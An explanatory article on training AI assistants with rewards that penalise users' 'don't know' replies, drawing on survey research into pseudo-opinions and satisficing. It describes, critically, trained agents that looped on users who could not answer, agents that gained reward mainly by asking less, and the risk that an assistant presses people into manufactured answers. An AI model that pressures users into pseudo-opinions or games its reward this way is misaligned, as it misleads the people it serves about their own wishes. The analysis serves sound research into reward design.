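# Training AI assistants to get fewer "don't know" and "don't care" replies: what the reward optimizes

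## How assistants are trained on users' replies, and what "don't know" can mean

AI assistants often receive requests that leave out something they need to know, such as the tone of an essay or the intended readers of a report. The assistant can guess, or it can ask a clarifying question about what the user wants, before or during the task. Some developers use reinforcement learning to train assistants to ask better questions. In this method, the assistant acts, a program computes a number (the reward) from what happened, and training makes behaviour with a high reward more frequent.

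When an assistant asks a question, users who don't have an answer may reply "I don't know" or "I don't care", or stop replying. A designer who treats this as a sign of a bad question can lower the reward whenever it happens, and the assistant will then learn to make it happen less often. It may do so by finding out what people want, or by getting answers out of people who had none. Survey researchers have argued about a similar problem for decades, because pollsters must also decide what to do with respondents who say "don't know".

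### The training loop

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained an assistant, a small open language model with 8 billion parameters, to ask about pictures. They split long descriptions of photographs into separate details, hid between one and fifteen of these, and had a language model rewrite the rest as a short request. The assistant saw only this request and could ask one question for each hidden detail. A user simulator, a second language model playing the user, had the full description and answered the questions. It was instructed never to volunteer a detail the assistant had not asked about. When the questions ran out, the assistant wrote its own description of the picture, and the reward was the share of hidden details that a judge model found in it.

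The assistant held 32 conversations about the same request, and the training program subtracted the group's average reward from each conversation's reward. It then adjusted the model to make the assistant's words in above-average conversations more probable and its words in below-average conversations less probable. This doesn't require anyone to label individual questions as good. If conversations where the assistant asks early about the animal in the foreground keep earning higher rewards than those where it asks about the light, questions about the animal become more common. With a simulated user who answered everything, the trained assistant recovered 78.2% of the hidden details and the untrained one 27.7%. When neither could ask questions, they recovered 13.6% and 14.8%, so the gain came from the questions.

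The reward can be given for single turns as well as whole conversations, and it can measure almost anything. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents eight practice environments built around simulated users. In one, the assistant has to uncover a traveller's preferences before recommending a booking. In another, it has to argue a user out of a position, and it succeeds if the user's attitude changes. Both environments use the same training procedure.

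Real users can replace the simulator. The software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, partly this way, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor gives customers a version of the model, collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from their sessions, converts their reactions into rewards, adjusts the model and tests it before release. Each cycle takes about five hours. The company reports how often the model's edits stay in the customer's code and how often the customer sends a dissatisfied follow-up. In one comparison, such follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

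An "I don't know" can lower the reward directly or indirectly. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) subtracts 0.1 for each question that a simulated user ponders and then cannot answer. The reward that M R and colleagues use has no term for "don't know", but the number of questions is fixed, so a question that gets no information uses up a chance to ask a better one. This lowers the final score, and training makes the assistant less likely to ask the uninformative question.

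### Which behaviours count as disengagement

Designers look to users' behaviour because users seldom give feedback outright. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations in which fewer than 4% contained any feedback, much of it as vague as "wrong". They distinguish explicit feedback, such as a rating or a correction, from implicit feedback, which a system infers from what people do. Recommender systems have long relied on implicit feedback. Their operators usually care about whether people come back, but return visits are rare, come late and are hard to attribute to any one recommendation. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) therefore describes a search through roughly a thousand features of a session for those that predict a later return and can be used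 as rewards in its place.

In conversation, the usual stand-ins are disengagement signals, meaning any user behaviour that a designer reads as withdrawal. Published lists of these signals are broad. The rules in *HERALD* (Liang, Liang and Yu, 2021) flag a user's turn as disengaged if it complains about the system, shows dislike of the topic (as in "I don't care"), asks to stop or change the subject, or ends on a non-positive note. "I don't know" belongs to the last group, together with "No" and "Yeah. Okay." That group covered 20% of turns in a set of conversations with a film chatbot, while the other three together covered 9%. It covered 5% in a second, text-based collection, so the frequency depends a good deal on the system and the setting. Liang and colleagues suggest that a detector trained from these rules could supply feedback while a dialogue system learns. They also saw that the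 words alone can mislead, and their rules do not flag a user who says they don't know their favourite animated film but then names a candidate and mentions that their sister loves it.

Cruder measures don't require interpreting what the user says. The chatbot in *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2022) drops a line of conversation about the user's opinions when a reply has fewer than four words, unless it contains a phrase of agreement such as "me too". A reply of "me too" therefore counts as interest, but "not sure" does not. *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting* (2024) describes a spoken system that calls in a human operator after four seconds of silence or two very short turns in a row. Its designers assumed that a user's silence has one of two different causes: the user cannot think of a response or does not want to go on.

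Users may stop replying because they have lost interest, but also because they have got what they came for. In *Having Lunch Now* (2025), a study of an agent that helps people plan their day, 109 of 336 conversations ended with the agent's last message unanswered. The researchers also coded skipped questions and minimal or vague replies as disengagement, though they acknowledge that one participant may have meant to answer in a separate message and lost the chance because the agent had already moved on.

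Any of these signals can enter a reward as a negative term. All it takes is a program that detects the signal.

### What a no-opinion reply can mean

A no-opinion reply states no view. The two main kinds are "don't know", when the person has no answer available, and "don't care", when the person is indifferent, but people use the two phrases loosely. *Using ‘Don’t Know’ Responses in a Survey of Oncologists Regarding Medicinal Cannabis* (Bolcic-Jankovic, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) summarizes how earlier survey researchers explained such replies. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser interpreted them as momentary hesitancies, evasions or signs of ambivalence. Jon Krosnick linked them to ambiguous questions, intimidation, self-protection and satisficing, which means giving an acceptable answer with less mental effort than an accurate one needs.

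Suppose an assistant asks the student what tone the essay should have, and the student replies "I don't know". At least nine different states could produce this reply.

| State | The student's situation | Would a designer want fewer such replies? |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | Has never thought about tone and holds no view that would settle it | No. The assistant should ask about something else |
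| Indifference | Can imagine a formal essay and a chatty one and is happy with either | No. The assistant should pick one |
| Preference not yet in words | Would recognise the right tone on the page but has no name for it | Yes. Two sample openings might do it |
| Preference that takes effort to retrieve | Could recall, with a minute's thought, which earlier essay the teacher liked | Yes, if the answer is worth the minute |
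| Question not understood | Takes "tone" to mean the argument of the essay | Yes. The assistant should reword the question |
| Missing fact | Wants whatever the course rules require and has not read them | Yes, but the answer is in the rules |
| Ambivalence | Wants warmth for the reader and formality for the mark | Partly. The conflict is worth hearing about |
| Unwillingness to say | Has a reason for wanting a certain tone and would rather keep it private | Doubtful |
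| Fatigue | Has already answered six questions and wants the essay | Yes, through fewer questions |

Survey methodologists sort the cases similarly. According to *‘Don’t Know’ Responses to Survey Items on Trust in Police* (2017), a "don't know" can be a true answer, so reducing such replies is not always advisable. The ones to reduce come from unwillingness to reveal an answer or lack of effort in forming one. The point about effort applies readily to assistants, but the point about unwillingness applies less well. A pollster needs the concealed opinion to estimate what a population thinks, whereas an assistant can usually write a decent essay without it, and the student may have good reason not to reveal it.

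"Fewer" is also ambiguous. The count can fall because the assistant stops asking questions that have no answer, or because the same student answers the same question with "formal" instead of "don't know". If the student has no preference or is indifferent, only the first change is an improvement.

A small calculation shows how little we can learn from the reply about which case applies. M R and colleagues define the value of a question as the expected worth of the best result after hearing the answer, minus the expected worth of the best result without asking. Suppose the right tone is worth 1 and the wrong tone 0, and 60% of the students who have a preference want a formal essay.

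In one population every student has a preference, but a quarter of them cannot state it. If the assistant guesses "formal" for everyone, it scores 0.60 on average. If it asks, it scores 1 with three quarters of the students and still 0.60 with the rest, for an average of 0.90. Asking therefore adds 0.30, and a better question could add up to 0.10 more. In another population the same quarter is indifferent, so either tone scores 1 with them. Guessing now scores 0.70 and asking scores 1.00. Asking again adds 0.30, but a better question could add nothing more. In both populations one student in four replies "don't know", so a penalty on that reply would be the same size.

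Research systems differ in how they record the reply. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), the simulated user answers "No Preference" whenever its profile lacks an answer, so all nine states are reduced to missing profile data. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats indifference as one of the values a preference can take, so the assistant learns from the same reply and fills in an entry in the user's profile.

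### The dispute

In survey research, a nonattitude is the absence of any real opinion on the matter in question. A substantive answer states a view or preference, whether or not the person held it beforehand. A substantive answer from someone with a nonattitude is a pseudo-opinion, such as "formal" from the student who has never thought about tone. Acquiescence bias is the tendency to agree with a statement, or to say yes, whatever its content. It would lead the student to accept either "formal" or "chatty" if the assistant proposed it. Satisficing can lead a person to say "don't know" despite having a real preference, or to name the first option on a list.

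The boundary between a nonattitude and an opinion is not sharp. *“We Don’t Know” Means “They’re Not Sure”* (2021) analyzes 161 questions from 11 surveys between 1993 and 2019. The percentage of people who said "don't know" to a question explained about half the variation in the other respondents' average confidence in their answers. When more people say "don't know" to a question, those who do answer it tend to be less sure of their answers.

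When a "don't know" turns into an answer, the preference the assistant gets may be elicited, constructed or manufactured. An elicited preference is one the person already held, or was disposed to hold, before the question and can now state, as when the student remembers what the teacher liked. A constructed preference forms while the person answers questions, takes in information or looks at options. For example, the student reads two sample openings and finds that the plainer one suits the subject. A manufactured preference is a stated preference that comes from the wording, the options or the pressure to answer, and would have been different if these had been different, as when the student says "formal" because the assistant listed it first. If the answer is "formal", the training program receives the same word whichever kind of preference is behind it.

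There are three views on which of these a reward for fewer no-opinion replies will mostly produce. The first is that people say "don't know" because the question was bad or they didn't make the effort to answer it. On this view, most people have a preference that a clearer or easier question would bring out, so penalizing "don't know" teaches the assistant to ask better questions. The second view is that "don't know" is often the true answer, and an assistant that learns to avoid hearing it will collect pseudo-opinions. The third is that people form many of their preferences during the conversation. A student with no thoughts about tone can then come away with a real preference, and the question is whether seeing the samples in a different order would have led the student to the opposite one.

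## The view that "don't know" marks a bad question or a skipped effort

People who favour reducing "don't know" replies blame them on bad questions or on users who skip the effort of answering. Machine-learning researchers have built training systems around the idea that the question is at fault. The idea that users skip effort comes from survey research.

### A simulated user who has the answer

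Sun and colleagues built their training method, PPP (productive, proactive and personalized), around tasks with known solutions. The software tasks come from SWE-Bench, a collection of real faults in open-source programs. The research tasks come from BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions whose answers take a long search to find. A language model rewrites each task's precise description as a vague request that keeps at most one key detail, which cuts the average software description from 194 words to 11. The agent gets the vague request, while the simulated user keeps the precise description and answers the agent's questions from it.

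In one example, a simulated user complained of a confusing error after removing a column from a table of measurements over time. The agent explored the program, could not reproduce the error and asked which sequence of operations had led to it. The user described the sequence, and the agent fixed the fault.

The simulator also classifies each question by the effort it demands. A question is low-effort if the precise description contains the answer, because the user is assumed to have had this information in mind and left it out. A question is medium-effort if the simulated user cannot or will not answer it and says, for instance, "I don't know". Sun and colleagues regard this as a sign of "an unnecessary or poorly-posed query" that makes the user think without advancing the task. A question is high-effort if the answer goes beyond the description, which represents a user having to read documentation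 or search the code to reply.

The reward for one attempt is the sum of a task score, a term for the questions and a term for the user's preferences about how the agent should ask. The question term is +0.05 if every question was low-effort, -0.1 for each medium-effort question and -0.5 for each high-effort one. The preference term has a bonus of +0.05 and deductions for violations. The training program then counts any total above 1 as 1 and any negative total as 0. If we leave out the preference term and score a solved task as 1 and a failed task as 0, the rewards are as follows.

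| The simulated user's replies | Task solved | Task failed |
|---|---|---|
| Answers every question from the description | 1.05, clipped to 1 | 0.05 |
| Says "I don't know" once, answers the rest from the description | 0.9 | -0.1, clipped to 0 |
| Says "I don't know" three times, answers the rest from the description | 0.7 | -0.3, clipped to 0 |
| Goes beyond the description once, answers the rest from it | 0.5 | -0.5, clipped to 0 |

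When the agent solves the task, each "I don't know" costs it 0.1 until nothing is left, and the bonus is worth nothing because the total already stands at 1. When the agent fails, the first "I don't know" costs it the bonus of 0.05 and any further ones are free. Partial success falls in between. With a task score of 0.25, the reward drops to 0.15 after one such reply, 0.05 after two and 0 after three, and a fourth changes nothing. Apart from the small bonus, then, the penalty has an effect only while the agent has some task score to lose. (In the published formula, the program compares each clipped reward with the average of the group's unclipped rewards. This shifts all attempts at the same task by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.)

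The penalty is also small compared with the reward for solving the task. Suppose an agent solves 40% of its tasks without asking questions, and a certain question gets "I don't know" half the time. The penalty applies only when the user says "I don't know" and the agent solves the task anyway, which happens in 20% of attempts, so it lowers the average reward by 0.02. Asking the question still increases the average reward if getting an answer raises the success rate from 40% to more than 44%. An agent can therefore get more reward by asking questions that often fail, as long as the answers help enough.

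### What the training changed

Sun and colleagues trained a 36-billion-parameter model on one part of the software task, finding the functions that need repair. Letting the untrained model ask questions did not improve its task scores, because it asked poor ones. Training raised its proactivity score on this task from 43.70 to 75.55. That score comes from a separate binary measure, so the increase did not come simply from collecting bonuses. A version trained without the question term scored 37.75, lower than the untrained model, and asked more and more medium-effort and high-effort questions as training went on. An agent that is not penalized for taking up the user's time will apparently do so freely, which is a fair argument for some kind of penalty.

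With the full reward, the number of questions per session rose from 0.5 to 1.2, and most of the increase was in low-effort questions. Medium-effort questions became more common at first and then rarer. Sun and colleagues interpret this as the agent learning first to ask more and then what to ask. The clipping may contribute to the pattern, since wasted questions reduce the reward only slightly while many attempts still fail, and reduce it more as the agent improves. After training, the agent asked at least one question about every vague software request, up from half, and still rarely asked about precise ones.

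Sun and colleagues also compared versions of the reward to justify the size of the penalties. With neither penalties nor a bonus, the agent asked 4.65 questions on average, of which 2.39 were good. With penalties alone it asked 0.81, of which 0.72 were good. The share of good questions rose from 51% to 90%, but their number fell by more than two thirds. Adding the bonus raised the number of good questions to 1.02, while bad ones stayed at about 0.08. So the agent improved largely by asking less. This suits a user who dislikes interruptions, but it is a weaker result than learning to rephrase a question so that the user can answer it.

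Real users were fairly content with the trained agent. Sun and colleagues recruited 33 people with programming experience, who worked on software tasks with one of three agents without knowing which. The trained agent received an average overall rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the same model before training and 3.79 for OpenAI's GPT-5, a larger model that solved more of the tasks. The trained agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the others, but participants judged the number of its questions about right in 79% of cases.

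Some of them also complained that the questions were too many or too generic, and some reported that the agent got stuck in loops when they could not provide the details it asked for. It asked more high-effort questions than the other agents, although such questions had been negligible in the simulation. Sun and colleagues attributed this partly to the difference between simulated and real effort.

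The loops matter most here because they show how the agent deals with a person who has no answer. The reward may have encouraged them, since a third or fourth "I don't know" adds no penalty when the attempt is already failing. The study was also an easy test in this respect, because participants could see the full problem description and the correct fix on their screens, which gave them much the same information as the simulated user.

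### When only the form of the question is wrong

Two of the simulated users in PPP say "I don't know" even when the precise description contains the answer. One says it to any question that isn't multiple-choice. The other, an amateur, answers simple, general questions but says it to technical ones. If the agent asks the first user an open question, it loses 0.5 for ignoring the user's preference and another 0.1 for the "I don't know". If it asks the amateur a technical question, it loses 0.1 for the preference and 0.1 for the "I don't know". Even when the agent solves the task, its reward drops to 0.4 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

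These two users fit the argument about bad questions very well. They know no more than before, but they answer correctly instead of saying "I don't know" when the question takes a different form. Similarly, the student can't name the right tone but can choose between two sample openings.

The comparison is limited, because the simulated user is supposed to choose the option that matches its description. A student may choose an opening because it suits the essay, or because the assistant has offered two and the student feels expected to pick one.

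### What the hidden description contributes

The penalty on "I don't know" is defensible in PPP because the precise description truthfully answers nearly every question worth asking. If the simulated user says "I don't know", the question was either about something outside the description or in a form that this user doesn't accept. Either way, the agent should have asked something else or asked differently.

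The description also protects against invented answers. If the agent presses the simulated user until the user says something that isn't in the description, the simulator classifies the question as high-effort and subtracts 0.5, five times the penalty for "I don't know". An agent in this environment therefore does better to accept the "I don't know". Invented answers are of little use to it anyway, because the program checks the agent's work against a correct solution.

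Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) also rely on hidden answers in *IntentRL*. Their agent questions the user before a second agent spends perhaps half an hour researching and writing a report. They took detailed requests from a benchmark, removed the specific constraints and treated these as the user's hidden intents. They added intents from the benchmark's grading rubrics wherever a requirement depended on the user's preferred focus or perspective. A program compares each question's meaning with the listed intents and the conversation so far. It flags the question as irrelevant if it is too far from every intent, and as repetitive if it is too close to earlier turns. A language model answers from the list only if the question passes both checks.

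A flagged question earns nothing for its content and brings a deduction. Luo and colleagues added the deductions because, after a first round of training on prepared dialogues, their agent repeated itself, asked irrelevant questions and reacted stubbornly to what users told it. But their list of intents is a more questionable standard than a repaired program, because it equates what the user wants with what the graders look for. If a real reader cares about something the rubric omits, a question about it still counts as irrelevant.

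Suppose a developer applies the PPP reward to an assistant that asks a real student about the tone of an essay. There is no precise description of the essay, so "I don't know" no longer shows that the question was bad. The penalty for invented answers also stops working, because the program has nothing to compare an answer like "formal" with. It would probably treat the answer as easily given and award the bonus. There is also no correct essay to check the result against. The developer can carry over only the penalty on "I don't know" unchanged, since it requires only the user's words.

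### The user who saves effort

People can also say "don't know" to a clear question about a topic they have a view on. Krosnick's 1991 theory of satisficing explains this by the effort of answering. Roberts, in *Satisficing in Surveys*, traces the concept to a 1956 work by Herbert Simon. Krosnick and Duane Alwin brought it into survey research in 1987.

The theory builds on the four-step account of how people answer questions in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988). A person first interprets the question, then retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings from memory, combines these into a judgement, and finally turns the judgement into one of the available responses. The student the assistant asks about tone has to work out what "tone" means here, recall what the teacher wrote on earlier essays, weigh the teacher's taste against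 the subject, and express the result in a word such as "formal".

Careful respondents do all of this thoroughly, which Krosnick called optimizing. In weak satisficing, people go through every step but with less care. They may take the first acceptable option on a list or agree with whatever the question asserts. In strong satisficing, they skip one or more steps. They may say "don't know", answer at random, give every item in a list the same rating, or choose to keep things as they are when asked about a policy change. A student who is asked "formal, neutral or chatty?" satisfices weakly by stopping at "formal" because it is good enough, and strongly by saying "don't know" without thinking about tone.

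According to Krosnick, people satisfice more when the question is difficult, when they are less able to answer it and when they are less motivated to try. Roberts reproduces the relation as a formula, with constants a₁, a₂ and a₃ for the weight of each factor:

probability of satisficing = (a₁ × difficulty) ÷ (a₂ × ability × a₃ × motivation)

The formula can give results above 1, so it is best read as a claim about how the factors combine. Suppose 5% of people satisfice on an easy question when they are well motivated. Under the formula, doubling the difficulty or halving the motivation raises this to 10%. Doing both raises it to 20%, whereas adding the two increases would give only 15%. A harder question therefore increases satisficing more when people are less motivated.

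For an assistant, the theory explains why sample openings and fewer questions might help. Sample openings make the question about tone easier because the student has to recognise a suitable tone rather than describe one. Asking fewer questions keeps the student motivated, and briefly explaining what the answer will change may also help with this. Users of an assistant also have an incentive that most survey respondents lack, because they will have to use the resulting essay. But a user who expects the assistant to guess well has little reason to think hard about its questions.

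### How well the evidence supports the theory

Roberts reviewed 141 studies published between 1987 and 2015 that compared the quality of answers under conditions in which satisficing should be more or less common. Thirty-eight looked at "don't know" replies or at questions with a no-opinion filter. Of these, 24 reported at least one effect in the direction satisficing theory predicts, and 8 reported an effect in the opposite direction. Support was weaker for acquiescence, where the corresponding numbers were 8 and 6 out of 24 studies.

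The claim that the factors multiply has less support. Of the 64 studies that measured more than one factor and so could have tested it, only half reported any significant interaction. An early test by Krosnick and Alwin had mixed results. *Satisficing* (1987) describes more satisficing among respondents with less cognitive sophistication, but not among those with little interest in the topic. Low interest should reduce motivation, so the second result contradicts the theory's prediction. Roberts also observes that few of the reviewed studies measured satisficing directly. Most inferred it from the replies, and when the expected pattern did not appear, researchers tended to conclude that their respondents had not been satisficing rather than question the theory.

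This way of inferring satisficing seriously weakens the theory as support for a penalty on "don't know". Education was the most common measure of ability in the reviewed studies. If people with less schooling say "don't know" more often, they may be avoiding effort that is greater for them, or they may have formed fewer opinions on the matters pollsters ask about. Both explanations predict the same correlation. Personal importance, the most common measure of motivation, has the same weakness, because people are more likely to have formed a view on something they care about.

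Krosnick counts having a settled attitude on the topic as part of a person's ability to answer. This is reasonable in a theory of effort, since a ready-made opinion is easy to report. But the theory then fits two kinds of people who say "don't know" equally well: those who have never formed an opinion and those who have one but don't bother to retrieve it.

Randomized comparisons can separate the two explanations better. Researchers can ask the same question early in a long interview for one randomly chosen group and late for another. Random assignment makes the groups roughly equal in how many people hold an opinion. If more people say "don't know" when the question comes late, and the questions in between were unrelated to the topic, tiredness or impatience is a more plausible cause than a lack of opinions. A developer could vary the position of a clarifying question in the same way. This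 would show how many "don't know" replies come from fatigue, but not how many of the rest are true.

### What the theory predicts about no-opinion options

An explicit "don't know" option signals that people may stop before they have finished thinking. If the theory is right, offering one should produce more "don't know" replies, and the extra replies should come disproportionately from difficult questions and from people with little ability or motivation to answer.

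If this view is right, removing the "don't know" option should recover some real opinions, because people who would have skipped the effort of retrieving an opinion may now retrieve it. Their answers should be about as good as everyone else's. They should be about as stable when the researcher asks again a month later, and fit the person's other views about as well. If the people who had been saying "don't know" really had no opinion, their answers should be noisier, and adding them should lower the quality of the data. Krosnick and colleagues tested predictions of this kind in survey experiments published in 2002.

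The theory also gives a reason to doubt that removing "don't know" would reduce satisficing much. The formula includes difficulty, ability and motivation, but has no term for the options offered. Removing one option does not make the question easier or the respondent more interested, so the tendency to satisfice should stay about the same. People can still name the first option, agree with the question or choose at random. For someone in a hurry, answering "formal" takes no more effort than answering "don't know" when the assistant has just listed it. An open question gives people less to copy, which may push some to search their memory, though others will say the first word that comes to mind.

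Satisficing theory therefore supports some ways of reducing "don't know" replies much better than others. If the assistant shows the student two openings at the start of the conversation, the question is easier and comes before the student gets tired. If the assistant repeats "formal or chatty?" until the student picks one, "don't know" becomes the more tiresome reply, and the student can stop the questions by picking either option without thinking about tone.

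## The view that "don't know" is often the true answer

Other survey researchers think that most people who say "don't know" are telling the truth, and that many who give an answer should have said "don't know" too. On this view, the student who picks "formal" to end the questions is a common case. The evidence comes from asking people the same question several times and asking them about things that do not exist.

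### Answers that change between interviews

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse used a study that asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews. If everyone had answered at random, 10 in 20 would have.

The 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers as well as the 1958 answers did, which suggests that people weren't simply changing their minds. If they had been, answers four years apart should have agreed less than answers two years apart. For example, if everyone had a 35% chance of switching sides in each two-year period, 65% would be on their original side after two years, but just under 55% would be after four.

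Converse therefore proposed a "black and white" model, in which some people hold a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random each time. If 30 of 100 people had a fixed opinion, half of the other 70 would pick the same side twice by chance, so 65 people, or 13 in 20, would take the same side both times. The number would be the same after four years, because random answers do not drift.

The model fitted almost perfectly for a question about whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electric power. Converse had chosen this question for the test because it was abstract and remote from most people's experience. He estimated that less than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on it. The model fitted the other questions somewhat less well, which he attributed to a small group of people who had really changed their minds.

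Critics blamed the questions for the inconsistent answers. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, estimated how much error vague questions and response categories introduce, and concluded that this error explained nearly all the inconsistency. A person who leans slightly towards private business may answer a vague question either way, depending on how they read it that day.

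If researchers record only which side people take, three interviews cannot distinguish a public that mostly has no opinion from one in which everybody has an opinion but reports it unreliably. Suppose all 100 people have a real leaning, and each gives the matching answer 77% of the time. About 65 of them will take the same side in two interviews, whether the interviews are two or four years apart. Both accounts also predict that half of the people who switch sides between the first two interviews will switch back by the third, and that about 73% of those who did not switch will take the same side again.

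Converse searched the open-ended parts of the interviews for people who had brought up an issue unprompted. Their answers to the set questions on that issue were much more stable than other people's, nearly as stable as party loyalty. If vague wording were the only cause of unstable answers, these people's answers should have been unstable too.

Freeder, Lenz and Turney, in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”* (2019), found a similar pattern in later surveys. In an American study that interviewed the same people in 1972 and 1976, they combined each person's answers to four economic questions into one score per year. Among people who correctly said which presidential candidate was further left on all four issues, the 1972 and 1976 scores had a correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Among people who got all four wrong, the correlation was 0.36.

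They used combined scores because of an opposing argument. In 2008, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder showed that averaging many questions about one broad area, such as government involvement in the economy, reveals stable preferences. They took this as proof that flaws in single questions make people's views look unstable. Freeder and colleagues reply that averaging reduces random noise from any source, including people who have no settled view. They estimate that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. Some of those views may be borrowed, since people who know where their party stands can repeat its position each time.

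Jenke and King (2026) reject both explanations in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, the newest contribution to the debate. They repeated two-option questions within the same survey, a few questions apart, usually asking people to choose between two hypothetical candidates. Across 53 surveys, 23% of people changed their answer. In four experiments, improving the wording made no significant difference. In another, they told people that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, and asked them to vote in four such contests. Although A was always the better bet, 45% did not choose A every time. Jenke and King conclude that people answer partly at random even when they know what they prefer.

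This makes unstable answers weaker evidence that people have no opinion. About 35% of people switched sides between Converse's interviews, and some of them would probably have switched within minutes. A developer who asks the student about tone twice and gets "formal" and then "chatty" learns little from that one change.

### Opinions on laws that do not exist

Researchers can avoid the problem by asking about something they have made up. Nobody can already hold an opinion on it, so every substantive answer is a pseudo-opinion.

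The best-known example is poorly documented. In 1947, the market researcher Sam Gill reported in the magazine *Tide* that 70% of respondents had given an opinion on the Metallic Metals Act, which he had invented. They could choose among four statements, ranging from "a good move" for the United States to "no value at all". Gill did not report how many people he had asked, who they were or how hard the interviewers had pressed them. Schuman and Presser looked for records of the study in 1981, found none and concluded that it was best treated as an anecdote.

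Later studies found lower figures. George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which was also made up. A third of them took a side, according to the university's news item *Vanity Fair* (2019), and *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of this research, reports 33% of a Cincinnati-area sample. Schuman and Presser asked about two real bills that hardly anyone could have known, the Agricultural Trade Act and the Monetary Control Act. In their national sample, 26% to 31% offered an opinion.

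How many people answer depends heavily on how the researcher asks. In a 1983 experiment on filter questions, Bishop and colleagues explicitly offered some respondents a "no opinion" option, and pseudo-opinions fell from about 30% to 10%. About two thirds of the people who would otherwise have answered were apparently willing to admit having no opinion once the interviewer made this acceptable.

Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986), in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, studied the pressure to answer survey questions by running a split-ballot experiment with three invented issues, which they then repeated. They concluded that people answer largely because of how interviewers word the questions and handle "don't know" replies. A questionnaire item on willingness to admit ignorance had little or no relation to whether people answered. The interview therefore seems to matter more than a personal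 reluctance to look ignorant, although one item is a weak measure of that reluctance. Black respondents and people with less education were more likely to give opinions. If pressure from an assistant works similarly, it will produce more pseudo-opinions among some users than others.

The pattern was different in Britain, where Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found that people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to evaluate policies that did not exist. People who knew more about politics were less likely to, but this effect was weaker. Between 10% and 15% of respondents gave a pseudo-opinion. Interest had a larger effect when the interviewer asked about it before the invented issue. Perhaps people who have just called themselves interested feel that they ought to have a view. An assistant that first asks the student how much they care about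 style could create the same sense of obligation, and the student's enthusiasm would not show that their later answers are well founded.

### Guessing or inferring a meaning

The main objection to this evidence is that people may infer from a law's name what it probably does and report a real attitude towards that, rather than make up an answer. In Smith's example, a person who supports measures against inflation assumes from the name that the Monetary Control Act is one, and so supports it. Smith distinguishes this from mistaking the act for a real one that the person knows, which seems to be rare, and from choosing an answer blindly to hide ignorance.

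Schuman and Presser had two reasons for favouring this explanation. Nearly two thirds of the people with an opinion on the Agricultural Trade Act supported it, whereas coin flips would have produced an even split. They also recorded 35 interviews, and in most of them the respondents seemed, from their remarks, to be trying to work out what the question meant. Sturgis and Smith add that in Britain, answers to obscure questions were correlated with confidence in the government.

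Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys*, find this evidence weak. People who agree with the question to save effort would also produce an uneven split. Those who express confidence in the government may be the same people who answer carelessly. And respondents may think aloud to show the interviewer that they are making an effort.

Andersen and colleagues tested the explanations without an interviewer by surveying 1,288 adults in Germany online in August 2019. Participants rated 14 organisations as mostly positive or mostly negative. Eight were real, including Greenpeace and the United Nations, and six were invented. A random half saw a "don't know" option. The others could skip an item by clicking "continue", but the researchers did not tell them this.

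| Invented organisation | Gave an opinion without a "don't know" option | Gave an opinion with the option | Share of opinions that were positive, without the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Court | 86% | 63% | 80% |
| Coastal Aid Agency | 78% | 41% | 83% |
| Prague Energy Transition Initiative | 65% | 22% | 66% |
| German Nuclear Forum | 66% | 24% | 50% |
| World Space Agency | 59% | 21% | 66% |
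| Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation | 40% | 7% | 58% |

On average, the "don't know" option cut pseudo-opinions from about 66% to 30%. Without the option, the rate was twice what Bishop and colleagues found in Cincinnati, although this survey had no interviewer. Apparently, a form that seems to require an answer can by itself put considerable pressure on people. Even with the option, almost two thirds gave an opinion on the Environmental Court.

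The names influenced the answers. Without the "don't know" option, the share of people giving an opinion on the Environmental Court was 23 percentage points higher, and 21 of those points were positive opinions. Random answers would have split the extra opinions evenly. A habit of clicking "mostly positive" doesn't explain the results either, because opinions on the German Nuclear Forum were evenly divided. People seem to have relied on their attitudes to the environment and nuclear power. The name Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation offered almost no clues, and it drew the fewest opinions.

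The researchers also measured response times and found that people who gave opinions answered faster on average. They should have taken longer if they were carefully working out what an unfamiliar name might mean. Each extra second a person spent on an item, beyond their usual time, lowered the chance of an opinion by about one percentage point. People who were slower overall also gave fewer opinions, by three to four points per second. The average response took only about three seconds.

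Andersen and colleagues conclude that people do infer a meaning from the name, but quickly and with little thought, which makes their answers a form of weak satisficing. There is some doubt about this, because pseudo-opinions became more common again among the slowest participants, and an earlier presentation of the same survey, *Using Fictitious Issues to Investigate Cognitive Processes in Surveys* (Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues, 2020), had found evidence for both guessing and inferred meaning. Some people without the "don't know" option may have been slow because they needed time to discover that they could skip the question. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the relation between speed and opinions did not differ significantly between people with the option and people without it.

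So the objection is partly right. Many pseudo-opinions express a real attitude, but towards something other than what the question asked about. The Monetary Control Act was about bank regulation. People who supported it because they wanted lower inflation had a sincere view about inflation but none about the act. They might have answered differently if the same bill had had another name, so their support for it looks manufactured.

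Suppose the assistant asks whether a student's essay should have a "discursive register". The student doesn't know the term but says yes because it sounds academic. The assistant can use the student's wish to sound academic, but if it treats the answer as a preference for a discursive register, it may write an essay the student dislikes. The assistant has an advantage over a pollster because it can show the student a paragraph in that register and ask again.

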